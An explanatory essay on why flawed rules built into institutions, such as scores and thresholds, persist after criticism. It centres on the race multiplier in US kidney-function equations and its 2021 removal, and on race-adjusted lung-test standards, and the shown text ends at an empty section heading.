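# Why flawed rules built into institutions persist after critics identify them

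## What is an embedded rule, and what does it mean for one to be flawed?

An embedded rule is a formula, score, variable or threshold that an institution has built into its routine, so that staff apply it without deciding each time whether to use it. Hospitals use such rules to decide who sees a specialist, lenders to price loans, courts to set bail, and benefits agencies to determine how many hours of home care a person gets. Most of these rules attract little attention, but some have stayed in use for years after drawing published criticism, occasionally very strong.

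A rule is embedded when nobody decides case by case whether to use it. It need not run on a computer. A US health department regulation against discrimination in patient care covers triage flowcharts as well as software, according to *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

An imaginary clinic has a limited number of places on a rehabilitation course. The inputs to its decision are a patient's grip strength in kilograms and walking speed in metres per second. The formula adds grip strength to 20 times walking speed to give a score, which is low for a frail patient. The threshold, the score at which the decision changes, is 50. The action is to offer a place to anyone who scores below it. A woman with a grip strength of 26 kilograms who walks at 1 metre per second scores 26 + 20 = 46 and gets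 a place.

Suppose the formula also multiplies the score by 1.15 for patients whom the clinic's records put in group B, because an old study found people in group B somewhat stronger on average. If the woman is in group B, her score becomes 46 × 1.15 = 52.9 and she gets no place, though nothing about her body is different. The adjustment changes the decision only for group B patients whose unadjusted scores lie between about 43.5 (50 ÷ 1.15) and 50. So most people who work with the rule will never see it go wrong, and a doctor who reads "53" on a screen has no particular reason to ask what the score was before the adjustment.

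A step like this is called a race correction when the recorded group is a race. The standard American equation for kidney function long contained one. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones, 2020) gives a partial list of others, from heart surgery to obstetrics. In the heart surgeons' calculator, changing a low-risk bypass patient's race from white to Black raised the estimated risk of death from 0.492% to 0.586%.

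### Four kinds of flaw

A rule like the clinic's can be wrong in at least four ways, and they call for different repairs.

- The target is wrong: a hospital wants to find its sickest patients and uses a score that predicts their medical bills.
- An input stands in badly for something else: a crime-risk score counts prior arrests as a measure of past offending, although police patrol some neighbourhoods far more heavily than others.
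- The data are unrepresentative or out of date: a formula fitted to the people of Boston thirty years ago scores the people of Indianapolis today.
- The threshold is in the wrong place: a cut-off for surgery treats a missed cancer and a needless operation as equally bad.

Medical bills and arrests are proxies, measurable quantities used in place of something hard to measure. A proxy does the most damage when it is the target, because the whole system then works towards it. A mis-specified objective is a target that a system predicts or maximises but that differs from what its users want.

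More data will not repair one. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, explain this with a story about two engineers. One finds that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces, collects more pictures of women, and sees the problem shrink. Her colleague has a model that rates women as weaker job candidates. He copies her remedy and nothing changes, because his model learned from human ratings of candidates, and further ratings from the same source carry the same slant. Her flaw lay in the sample and his in the target. (Suresh and Guttag themselves distinguish six sources of harm, among them the misuse of a sound model for a job its makers never intended.)

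The right threshold for acting on a risk estimate depends on the benefit B of acting on a true case and the harm H of acting on a false one. For a person with risk p, acting is worthwhile when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × H, so the threshold t should satisfy t ÷ (1 − t) = H ÷ B. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The often recommended threshold of 10% means accepting up to nine needless advanced operations for each one that a patient needed. When clinicians from several countries discussed where to set it, their answers ranged from 5%, which means accepting up to nineteen needless operations, to 40%, which means accepting up to one and a half. Because the choice depends partly on values, reasonable people can disagree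 about it, and a threshold can be badly placed even when every risk estimate is right.

### What the usual tests can and cannot show

Validation means testing a rule's outputs against data to decide whether it is fit for use. The two main measures are the AUC (area under the curve) and calibration. The AUC is the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen person who had the outcome above a randomly chosen person who did not; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted rates of the outcome match observed rates, overall or within a group. If a well-calibrated score gives a hundred people a risk of 10%, about ten of them should have the outcome.

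Here are ten invented people, five from each of two groups.

| Person | Group | Predicted risk | Had the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 80% | yes |
| 2 | A | 60% | yes |
| 3 | A | 40% | no |
| 4 | A | 10% | no |
| 5 | A | 10% | no |
| 6 | B | 50% | yes |
| 7 | B | 45% | yes |
| 8 | B | 30% | yes |
| 9 | B | 15% | no |
| 10 | B | 10% | no |

Five people had the outcome and five did not, which makes 25 pairs of one person with the outcome and one without. The score ranks 24 of these pairs correctly. In the other pair, person 8, who had the outcome, ranks below person 3, who did not. The AUC is therefore 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96, which would usually be considered excellent.

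Calibration looks different. In group A the predicted risks add up to 2.0 cases, and there were two. In group B they add up to 1.5, but there were three, so the score predicts only half of that group's cases. If an agency helps everyone with a predicted risk of 50% or above, it reaches both of the people in group A who needed help but only one of the three in group B. Checking calibration on all ten people together would reveal some of this error, since the score predicts 3.5 cases and there were five. But if the score had also overstated group A's risk by 1.5 cases, the totals would have matched and the combined check would have shown no error.

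The AUC misses the problem because it depends only on how the estimates are ranked. Dividing every estimate from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, as Van Calster and colleagues point out, but even the women at highest risk would then be advised to avoid advanced surgery. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) describes an extreme case in which a score is slightly above 0.5 for everyone with the outcome and slightly below 0.5 for everyone without it. The score ranks people perfectly but is useless as an estimate of anyone's risk.

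The difference matters in practice. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a test of two British heart-risk scores on two million patients. QRISK2-2011 had an AUC of 0.771 and NICE Framingham 0.776, so Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, but it overestimated their risk. At the usual 20% threshold, it would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, against 110 for QRISK2. Systematic reviews have nonetheless found that researchers check calibration far less often than ranking. One reason may be that checking calibration requires a lot of data. A common suggestion for a precise calibration curve is at least 200 people with the outcome and 200 without, and an institution that wants to check each group separately needs that many in each.

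Neither measure detects a wrong target. A score that predicts medical bills can rank patients correctly by their bills, and get the amounts right in every group, while overlooking people who are ill but have low bills. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), standard validation tests whether a model predicts the proxy, not whether the proxy measures what matters. Testing the proxy requires comparing it with the thing it represents, which usually means finding other data. *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) draws on the social sciences, where researchers have long had to ask whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. It uses their experience to develop questions for an agency to answer about the prediction task and its data.

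### Critique, demonstrated error and agreed replacement

"Everyone knows the rule is wrong" can describe three different situations. A critique is an argument that a rule is mistaken or harmful. A demonstrated error is a finding, from data, that the rule or part of it does not do what it is meant to do. An agreed replacement exists when a body with authority over the rule has settled on what people should use instead. A rule can face critiques for years without a demonstrated error or an agreed replacement.

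The examples that Vyas and colleagues collected differ in how clearly their flaws have been established. The American Heart Association's score for patients admitted with heart failure added three points for anyone who was not Black, which made Black patients look safer, and the association gave no rationale. The lack of a rationale is a serious criticism, but it does not establish that the predictions were inaccurate. The STONE score, which estimates the chance that a patient with flank pain has a kidney stone, also gave three of its thirteen points for not being Black, as many as for blood in the urine. A separate team that tested the score on new patients found in 2016 that race did not predict stones at all. This was a demonstrated error, and the three points were still part of the score when Vyas and colleagues listed it four years later.

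In a third pattern, critics have an objection and a possible replacement, but the rule contains no error in the ordinary statistical sense. For example, an index of donor-kidney quality rated kidneys from Black donors lower because, in the data, those kidneys failed more often. Critics accepted the association but objected to using race to capture it, and some proposed testing donors for a gene, APOL1, instead.

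Vyas and colleagues propose that doctors ask three questions about any race correction: whether the evidence for it is robust, whether there is a plausible causal mechanism, and whether using it would relieve or worsen health inequities. A validation study can do much to answer the first question but much less to answer the second, and the answer to the third depends on what clinicians do with the score. Arguments over a rule can therefore last a long time, because defenders may be right that nobody has shown it to be inaccurate even when critics are right that nobody has shown why it should be there.

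Time to decision is the number of years from the first published critique to an authoritative decision to replace the rule, and time to replacement is the number of years from that decision until the replacement is in general use. For example, if the first critique is published in 2004, the responsible body decides to replace the rule in 2015, and most institutions have switched by 2019, the time to decision is eleven years and the time to replacement is four. If no authority has yet decided to replace a rule, the years since the first critique are a minimum for its time to decision. Both measures involve judgement, because an earlier critique may turn up in an obscure journal and "general use" has no exact threshold.

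The record of actual campaigns gives the split some support. Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024), in *The Fall of an Algorithm*, studied 40 algorithms that critics wanted withdrawn. They divided the process into six phases, separating the decision to withdraw an algorithm from its actual end. The time between events varied widely between cases. Stand-alone products such as chatbots were much easier to drop than algorithms that other parts of a bureaucracy depended on.

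Long delays in changing a flawed rule have three main possible explanations. Path dependence means that early choices make later changes harder, because other systems and habits grow up around the rule. Weak validation means that the institution's tests cannot reveal the flaw, or that nobody runs them, so the case for change never becomes conclusive. Default inertia is the tendency to keep the existing option because it is already in place, even when switching would involve little spending or risk.

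If weak validation alone kept a flawed rule in place, we would expect the decision to change it to be slow and the changeover to be quick. Path dependence should slow the changeover more than the decision, though officials who foresee the expense may also put off deciding. Most real cases probably involve a mix of the three.

### The selection problem

Flawed rules become famous because they lasted far too long or because someone exposed them. There is little record of those that an institution quietly fixed within a year, and none of those that nobody has noticed. Well-known cases therefore cannot show how often flawed rules persist.

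It can also mislead about causes. *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get* (Geddes, 1990) gives the classic demonstration. Scholars had noticed that the governments of fast-growing economies such as Taiwan, South Korea and Brazil all tightly controlled labour, and concluded that this helps growth. Geddes scored a much wider set of developing countries on the same scale. Among countries in East Asia, where growth was unusually fast, labour repression accounted for 56% of the variation in growth rates. Across the wider set it accounted for 7%, and the slope was slightly negative. Many slow-growing countries repressed labour too. Similarly, finding that every long-lived bad rule was deeply embedded in software would prove little about why they lasted if the short-lived ones were as well.

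The 40 cases that Johnson and colleagues assembled have this limit. Owners had abandoned 24 of the algorithms and were still using 16, but 60% is not the rate at which institutions drop flawed algorithms. The researchers drew on incident databases, research articles and expert contacts, kept only cases where owners had abandoned the algorithm or critics had called for them to, and favoured well-documented ones. They also counted a product as abandoned if a single customer had dropped it. On Geddes's account, a set like this can support an explanation of differences among the chosen cases, such as why one rule outlasted another.

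Samples that weren't chosen for their notoriety give better evidence about rates. Saelmans, Seinen and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation and Updating of Clinical Prediction Models*, systematically searched the medical literature and found 56 prediction models in clinical use. Developers had checked calibration for 32% of them, researchers had tested 27% on outside data, and 13% had been updated since going into service. These numbers fit the weak-validation explanation well, but they are weaker evidence about persistence, because a model that hasn't been updated may be new or may not need a change.

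Schulz (2003), in *Impermanent institutionalization*, starts from studies showing that, in some settings, the longer an organisation leaves a rule unchanged, the less likely it is to revise the rule and the more likely it is to suspend it outright. He reproduced this pattern in a simulation where organisations tolerated some obsolescence, and rules went without small repairs until they were past repairing. The simulation shows only that tolerance is enough to produce the pattern, and other causes might produce it too.

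## How did a race multiplier enter the kidney-function equation, and what ended it?

Doctors judge kidney function from a number that laboratories calculate. For about two decades, American laboratories raised that number for patients recorded as Black. The race correction dates from 1999. In September 2021, a national task force recommended dropping it, and most laboratories appear to have done so since. Few rules built into institutions have such a clear beginning and end, so this case gives a reasonable idea of how much of the delay came before the decision to drop the rule and how much after.

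### From creatinine to a filtration rate

Kidneys clean the blood by filtering it, and the volume they filter each minute is the glomerular filtration rate (GFR). Doctors can measure it directly by infusing a tracer such as iothalamate and timing how fast the kidneys clear it. Because that is laborious, costly and invasive, they usually estimate the rate from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that comes mostly from muscle. Failing kidneys clear less creatinine, so more of it stays in the blood. But the level also depends on how much creatinine the body makes. A muscular person, or one who has just eaten a lot of beef, can have a high level despite healthy kidneys.

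Laboratories therefore put the creatinine level into an equation, along with the patient's age and sex, to get an estimated GFR, or eGFR. Two American equations dominated. The MDRD equation of 1999 was named after Modification of Diet in Renal Disease, a trial of low-protein diets, and CKD-EPI 2009 after the Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration, a research group. For Black patients, MDRD multiplied the result by 1.21 and CKD-EPI 2009 by 1.159.

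For a man whose creatinine is above 0.9 milligrams per decilitre, CKD-EPI 2009 is:

eGFR = 141 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.209 × 0.993^age (× 1.159 if he is Black)

The negative exponent makes the estimate fall as creatinine rises. The result is in millilitres per minute, scaled to a standard body size. A patient whose estimate stays below 60 for three months has chronic kidney disease. Guidelines recommend referral to a kidney specialist when the estimate is below 30. A patient at 20 or below can start building up time on the transplant waiting list, which counts towards priority for a kidney.

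A man of 59 with a creatinine level of 3.5 has an unadjusted eGFR of 18.0, which is under the threshold of 20. If he is Black, the laboratory reports 18.0 × 1.159 = 20.9, and he accrues no waiting time for a transplant. Unless he starts dialysis first, he has to wait until his unadjusted eGFR drops to about 17.3 (20 ÷ 1.159), or to 16.5 if the laboratory uses the MDRD equation. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) cites modelling that put the median delay at 1.9 years.

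Whether the rule wronged this man depends on which figure is closer to his real filtration rate, and much of the later argument was about that question. If 20.9 is closer, he was treated like anyone else with the same kidney function.

### Why the equations had a race term

The MDRD researchers had measured filtration rates for 1,628 patients. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) recounts that the researchers fitted an equation to 1,070 of these patients and tested it on the other 558. They used stepwise regression, which goes through candidate variables and keeps those that improve the fit. The candidates included race, weight, diabetes and blood albumin. Race stayed in because Black participants had higher measured filtration than others with the same creatinine, age and sex.

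The data behind this were thin. The study had 197 Black participants and 1,304 white ones (Lutz, 2025, *Race-Neutral Clinical Calculators*). Staff assigned ethnicity by skin colour, and the analysis counted the 87 Hispanic, 17 Asian and 23 "other" participants as white.

The MDRD paper used muscle mass to explain its race coefficient after the fact, stating that "on average, black persons have greater muscle mass than white persons" and citing earlier studies. Mohottige and colleagues object that those studies relied on convenience samples and had no validated way of measuring muscle. But the coefficient, 1.21, came from a regression rather than from muscle measurements, so it could be correct even if the explanation was wrong.

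CKD-EPI 2009 drew on more than 8,000 people in ten studies and set the race multiplier at 1.159, because measured filtration was on average 15.9% higher in Black participants than in others with the same creatinine, age and sex. This is weaker support for the 1999 decision to include race than it looks, because the new data included the MDRD patients and the researchers kept the assumption that race belonged among the predictors. Many of the Black participants also came from a single trial of people with high blood pressure and no diabetes, although diabetes is a leading cause of kidney disease.

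Later studies disagree about how much of the racial difference in creatinine is due to muscle. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, cites a French study in which muscle, measured with CT scans, accounted for almost all of the difference between Black and white participants. *Estimated glomerular filtration rate equations in people of self-reported black ethnicity* describes an American cohort in which adding measures of body composition cut the race difference from 20% to 3.3%. But *The Metabolism of Creatinine and Its Usefulness to Evaluate Kidney Function* describes a study of dialysis patients, whose kidneys clear very little, in which the difference persisted after researchers adjusted for water inside the cells, a stand-in for muscle. Williams replies that the electrical method used for that adjustment measures muscle poorly.

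Muscle may well explain much of the American difference, then, but that would make recorded race a rough proxy for body composition. Mohottige and colleagues list studies in which the equations did badly in Ghana and South Africa, and others in which the multiplier substantially overstated kidney function among people of African ancestry in Europe. Williams answers that Black Americans have more lean tissue, 58.6 kg on average against 47.5 kg in Ghana. This is a fair defence of the multiplier for the average Black American, but it is less help to an American laboratory, which applies the same 1.159 to every patient recorded as "Black", whether they grew up in Accra or Atlanta.

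### The road to the 2021 decision

Beth Israel in Boston was the first hospital to drop the multiplier, in early 2017, after a campaign in 2016. Melanie Hoenig, a Harvard physician who worked on the change, told Lutz that the change took many meetings and that having friends in the laboratory helped. Some colleagues defended the multiplier as science, while others thought it rested on old racist ideas about Black bodies.

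The dispute became national in 2020. According to ADLM, an association for laboratory medicine, more than 700 physicians in San Francisco petitioned their laboratories to remove race from kidney reports. Large hospitals in Boston and Seattle were already moving to do the same, and a committee of the US House of Representatives also took an interest. In July the National Kidney Foundation, a patient charity, and the American Society of Nephrology, the professional body for kidney specialists, formed a joint task force.

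Some supporters of change did not want hospitals to make it one by one. Lesley Inker of Tufts Medical Center, a member of the task force, told CAP Today that her laboratory colleagues wanted a national conversation and "not having a unilateral move that's quick". They had a point, because the obvious quick fix, deleting the multiplier and leaving the rest of the 2009 equation alone, would have had large effects. *Prevalence of Chronic Kidney Disease Among Black Individuals in the US* estimated that it would put another 981,038 Black adults in the range for kidney disease, raising the share from 5.8% to 10.4%.

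The task force worked for about ten months. According to *The 2021 Chronic Kidney Disease Epidemiology Collaboration Race-Free Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (Charles, Lewis and colleagues, 2024), it considered 26 approaches, with and without race, and narrowed them to five. It judged these on six criteria, including agreement with measured filtration, the consequences for care, and how easily laboratories could adopt the method. On 23 September 2021 it recommended that every US laboratory immediately adopt a new race-free version of the CKD-EPI creatinine equation. It also called for wider testing of cystatin C, another substance that kidneys filter from the blood, whose level depends less on diet and race than creatinine's does.

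If the Beth Israel campaign of 2016 counts as the first critique, the decision to remove the multiplier took about five years. That is a minimum, since earlier criticism may have been published. The multiplier was 22 years old by the time of the decision.

New evidence about accuracy seems to have had a modest influence on when the multiplier was dropped. Charles and colleagues, who all work for the kidney foundation, say that a national conversation about racial equity focused attention on the equations. The multiplier had improved the fit to measured filtration, which was the test its makers set, and there was little pressure to re-examine it while that test remained the accepted one.

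### Why laboratories took years to switch

David Jones, a Harvard historian and physician who co-wrote *Hidden in Plain Sight*, told Lutz that he had expected persuasion to be the hard part. He said he "wasn't imaginative enough" to see that a recommendation only starts the process. The United States has over 6,000 hospitals, and each decides for itself. Many clinics send blood samples to outside laboratories, so a clinic that wants to change may have to wait for its laboratory to do so.

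The College of American Pathologists surveyed laboratories in March 2022, six months after the recommendation. The American Medical Association's *Replacing the faulty formula that led to inequity in kidney care* reports that 76.9% knew of the new equations but 30.3% had adopted them, so ignorance was evidently not the main obstacle. ARUP Laboratories, whose chief medical officer co-authored the survey, did not switch until that August. Charles and colleagues report that adoption had reached 65.8% by 2023.

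There is no good national figure after the 2023 survey, which the National Kidney Foundation of Michigan's *A Vision for Laboratory Testing for Chronic Kidney Disease in Michigan* (2026) still cited in March 2026. In the foundation's own survey, begun in January 2025, 5 of the 38 laboratories that answered the question (13%) had not yet switched. Only 42 of the 103 hospitals approached responded, and those with laboratories that had not switched may have been less likely to do so. But the two big commercial chains, Quest and LabCorp, began switching in late 2021, so the share of patients who get the new equation is probably higher than the share of laboratories using it.

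To change the equation, a laboratory has to reprogram its own system and make sure that the hospital's electronic records read the result correctly, which requires a standard code for each test. The kidney foundation got the committee that issues these codes to publish new ones within days, a job that normally takes at least six months. It also published instructions for laboratories and a model request to send to the IT department. This suggests that switching took real but moderate effort. Hoenig blames the programming, "and then, just inertia".

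The slow uptake of an earlier equation supports the argument about inertia. CKD-EPI 2009 was more accurate than MDRD, and KDIGO, the international guideline body, recommended it. Yet Williams cites a figure of more than 65% of North American laboratories still using MDRD. Both equations contained a race multiplier, so disagreement over race doesn't explain the slow switch. By comparison, the race-free equation's 30% uptake in six months was quick. Jonathan Genzen, the ARUP physician who worked on the survey, told the College of American Pathologists that it was much faster than the uptake of many earlier kidney equations. The controversy over race made the decision difficult, but it probably also sped up the replacement.

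The Washington State Department of Health reports in *Laboratory Stewardship in Chronic Kidney Disease* (2025) that small analysers and bedside instruments, such as those in emergency departments and cancer clinics, usually still have older equations such as MDRD built into their software. The department also warns laboratories that deleting the "African American" line from their lab reports is not the same as adopting the new equation.

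Drug dosing is further behind, and many dosing decisions still use the Cockcroft–Gault formula of 1976, which came from data on 249 hospitalised men. The formula has no race term, so the argument over race gave nobody a direct reason to replace it. In July 2026, the National Kidney Foundation (2026) announced a national effort to help hospitals move dosing to the 2021 equation.

### How well the new equation fits

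To build the 2021 equation, researchers removed race from the list of variables and estimated all the other constants again from the pooled data. For a man with creatinine above 0.9 it is:

eGFR = 142 × (creatinine ÷ 0.9)^−1.200 × 0.9938^age

The old equation gave the 59-year-old with a creatinine level of 3.5 an estimate of 20.9 if he was Black and 18.0 if he was not. The refitted equation gives him 19.3 regardless of race. Refitting therefore lowers Black patients' estimates and raises everyone else's, whereas deleting the multiplier would have changed only Black patients' estimates.

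Inker's team, which she led, tested the equation on 12 other studies with 4,050 participants, 14.3% of them Black, Titus reported. With every equation they compared, about 85% of estimates fell within 30% of measured filtration for both Black and non-Black patients. Accuracy within 30% is the usual standard, but it is loose, since any estimate from 14 to 26 passes for a patient whose true rate is 20.

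The equations differ more in their average error, a form of calibration. Williams takes these figures from the same validation work. A plus sign means the equation overstated kidney function.

| Equation | Black patients | Non-Black patients | Gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| CKD-EPI 2009, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 | 3.2 |
| CKD-EPI 2021, without race | −3.6 | +3.9 | 7.5 |

The new equation's error for Black patients was the same size as the old equation's but in the opposite direction. Its error for everyone else was larger, and the gap between the groups more than doubled. Anyone who thinks a fair equation should be equally accurate for both groups therefore has a reason to prefer the old one.

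However, averages over all patients can mislead about those near a threshold. In *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, Black participants whose measured rate was between 15 and 45 had a true average of 31.8. The 2009 equation gave 34.9 with the multiplier, an overestimate of 3.1, and 30.1 without it, an underestimate of 1.7. That overestimate is the closest thing to a demonstrated error in the dispute, and it lies in the range where doctors refer patients and start considering transplants.

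Evidence from England on equations without a race factor is mixed. *Test accuracy of glomerular filtration rate estimation with creatinine and cystatin C*, a study of adults with moderate kidney disease, found that the 2021 creatinine equation was less accurate in Black than in white people, but that removing the race factor from the older equation did not significantly reduce accuracy for Black people. Equations that included cystatin C showed no evidence of a difference in accuracy between ethnic groups. Adding cystatin C looks like the better fix, but it has spread far more slowly. In the 2023 survey, only 7.3% of laboratories had adopted the 2021 equation that combines it with creatinine.

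### The case for keeping race

Williams, a scientist at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, makes the fullest case for the old approach. He argues that the equation is meant to predict measured filtration and that race improves the prediction. In his view, a predictor can be useful without being biological, and even age in years is an imperfect guide to how far a body has aged. He also thinks critics should have compared patients by expected kidney function rather than by creatinine level. Under the 2009 equation, a Black patient needed a higher creatinine level to qualify for treatment, but patients with the same expected kidney function got the same recommendation.

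That last argument depends on how accurate the multiplier was. By Williams's own figures, the 2009 equation overestimated Black patients' kidney function by about three points more than other patients', which is a smaller gap than the new equation's but still not equal treatment.

Williams also objects to the change's effect on non-Black patients. According to projections he cites, the 2021 equation removes the diagnosis of kidney disease from 5.51 million non-Black adults and moves another 4.59 million to a milder stage. It also gives 434,000 Black adults a diagnosis and moves 584,000 to a more serious stage. Many of these people must be close to a cutoff, since the average shift is only a few points, and reclassifying them does not change how well their kidneys work. Even so, some of the 5.51 million have lost a diagnosis that measured filtration would have confirmed. Williams would prefer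 separate equations for Black and non-Black patients.

A lower estimate can bring a Black patient closer to a transplant, but one that is too low can also keep the patient from getting full-strength chemotherapy, because doctors use the same number to decide who can tolerate certain drugs. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients from early cancer trials. Removing the multiplier from the 2009 equation raised the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need an adjusted dose by 61% to 163%, depending on the drug.

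Williams also charges that the debate was cut short. He found fifty reviews, editorials and commentaries calling for abolition and no published rebuttal of their specific arguments, and says that the task force removed race without testing the critics' claims. The account from Charles and colleagues answers part of this, since the task force spent ten months considering 26 approaches, some of which kept race. Their reply on accuracy is more modest. They say that the new equation performs acceptably, that the effect on an individual patient is relatively small, and that the consequences do not fall disproportionately on any one group. They don't claim that it fits measured filtration better than the old equation did, and the figures would not support that claim. They accept a somewhat worse fit to avoid sorting patients by race. Whether that trade-off is ever justified is part of a wider argument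 about race-aware prediction, which kidney data alone can't settle.

Europe's laboratory federation, by contrast, still supports the 2009 equation, but without the multiplier for Black patients, according to the review *CYSTATIN C*. The refitted equation is less accurate for people who are not Black, and they make up most of the population in most European countries. KDIGO has advised since 2024 against using race at all.

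The choice of equation may matter little for most people. In *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation*, Huisman, Vosters and colleagues (2026) applied the old and new equations to 21,617 adults in Amsterdam. Whether a person was classified as having kidney disease was the same under both equations for at least 98.9% of each ethnic group. But the participants were mostly healthy, with an average age of 44, and most of those with kidney disease were classified as having it because of a urine test, which doesn't depend on either equation. Among Ghanaian participants, the number with an eGFR below 60 rose from 32 to 67 with the new equation. The study did not include measured filtration rates, so it cannot show which equation classified them correctly.

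### What removal did for patients

At Stanford Health Care, an evaluation of more than 500,000 adults found that the new equation made no detectable difference to how often doctors referred Black patients, or patients overall, to kidney specialists. A referral depends on a doctor noticing the number and acting on it, and on the specialist having room, so a shift of a few points can easily have no effect.

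Transplant waiting time is different because a fixed threshold determines when it starts and a single authority sets the rules for US transplants. That authority, the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), banned race-based kidney estimates from 27 July 2022, ten months after the task force reported. Transplant programs did not have to wait for every laboratory to update its software, because they could use any formula that omitted race, according to the national registry of transplant recipients (SRTR, 2024).

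The ban did not restore the waiting time Black patients had already lost, so the network ordered a correction. From 5 January 2023, every kidney program had to look for its Black candidates' old test results. If a result was above 20 with the multiplier and 20 or below without race, the program could apply to move the patient's starting date back to the date of that test. The 59-year-old with 20.9 on the old equation and 19.3 on the new one would qualify.

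Waiting-time corrections began slowly. The OPTN counted 6,103 completed in the first six months, but only 12 of 232 active programs had certified that they were finished. By June 2025, 21,119 candidates had regained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time, according to HealthDay's *Wait Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants*. The median gain was 1.7 years, but the mean, calculated from these totals, was 2.4, so some candidates had lost much more.

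These totals come from a study that Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues published in March 2026. They found that the transplant rate among Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings just after the policy began and then levelled off, with no significant change for other patients. *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that 7,484 of those who got time back had received a kidney by the end of the study. Many of them would have received one eventually anyway, so the benefit was getting it sooner.

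Fewer than one in three Black candidates received any correction to their waiting time. Some had no waiting time to regain, because doctors discovered their disease only when their kidneys had failed. Others probably lost time that nobody can now document. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as possible candidates. Staff restored between one month and 21 years of waiting time to each of 109 patients. Nine had died before staff reviewed their cases. Another 104 had no qualifying test result in the hospital's records, though for many of them the evidence may still exist in clinic, emergency department or commercial laboratory files that the transplant centre cannot search.

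## Why has the race adjustment in lung testing lasted longer?

For almost two decades, under professional guidelines, lung laboratories were supposed to interpret the same test result differently depending on the patient's recorded race. In April 2023 the American Thoracic Society (ATS), the professional body for US lung specialists, recommended one standard for everyone. This came about a year and a half after the kidney task force reported, but the change has gone less smoothly than it did in kidney testing. In 2024 the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs the country's largest integrated health system, stopped its changeover part-way. Yet the VA had ordered all its laboratories to adopt the race-free kidney equation by April 2022, about six months after the equation's release, according to *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* (List,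 Palevsky and colleagues, 2023). A general reluctance to change therefore can't fully explain why the race adjustment has lasted longer in lung testing.

### From a breath to a percentage

In spirometry, a patient takes a deep breath and blows it out hard into a machine, which records the volume exhaled in the first second (FEV1) and the total volume (forced vital capacity, or FVC). Neither number means much alone, because tall people have bigger lungs than short people and lungs weaken with age. Laboratories therefore divide each measurement by the volume that an equation predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. The result is the percent of predicted, and 80% is a common lower limit for normal. Newer guidelines recommend the z-score instead, which is the number of standard deviations from the prediction, and classify a result as low if it would fall in the lowest 5%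 of healthy people.

Race-specific equations include recorded race when predicting a patient's lung function. They lower the predicted value for Black patients, which makes a Black patient's measured result look healthier. The kidney multiplier also made Black patients look healthier, but it did so by raising their own results.

Suppose a Black man blows out 2.9 litres in the first second. The predictions below are invented for illustration.

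| Standard | Predicted FEV1 | Percent of predicted | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race-specific, for Black patients | 3.5 litres | 82.9% | normal |
| Race-neutral | 3.8 litres | 76.3% | impaired |
| Race-specific, for white patients | 4.0 litres | 72.5% | impaired |

Under the race-neutral standard, he may get further tests, an earlier diagnosis or a disability payment, but he may also lose his chance of becoming a firefighter. People disagree about how much air his lungs would move if they were healthy, not about the measured 2.9 litres.

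### How a lower standard became normal

John Hutchinson, a physician for a life insurance company, made the spirometer famous in 1846 with results from 2,130 people, whom he sorted by occupation, social status and body type. In the United States, the plantation physician Samuel Cartwright used the device to compare enslaved Black people with free white people. He reported a 20% "deficiency" in Black people's lungs and presented it as evidence that they were suited to slavery. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) recounts that the Black mathematician Kelly Miller rebutted such reasoning, with little effect. Neither Cartwright nor his successors had ruled out obvious alternative explanations, such as malnutrition and poor housing.

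The modern correction dates from 1974, when Rossiter and Weill compared Black and white asbestos workers and proposed a fixed factor of 1.132 to convert between white and Black standards. *Reform and Remedy for Imprecision and Inequity* (Khazanchi, Stanojevic and colleagues, 2025) quotes Rossiter and Weill's view that social or economic causes "may be unimportant", because other studies kept finding a large difference. The 1974 study also found that Black and white men needed the same breathing capacity for a given level of exercise, which weakened the case for adjusting for race when judging whether a man could still work. Even so, the American Medical Association put a fixed adjustment into its guide to rating disability in 1984, and the American Thoracic Society recommended one for the same purpose in 1986.

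Hospital laboratories were slower to adopt the race adjustment. Adibi and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed*, cite a 1990 survey of 181 laboratories in the US and Canada, which found that 53% applied no ethnic correction. Race-specific equations became the recommended standard for interpreting lung tests only in 2005.

In the 1990s the manufacturer Owens Corning tried to keep Black workers out of an asbestos lawsuit in Baltimore, arguing that their lungs did not meet the race-specific criteria for impairment. Judge Joseph Kaplan ruled against the company in March 1999. If the critique dates from that case, the decision took 24 years, compared with about five for the kidney multiplier. Both figures are minimums, but the lung figure understates the delay more, because critics such as Miller had objected long before the case.

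### What the race-neutral equation changes

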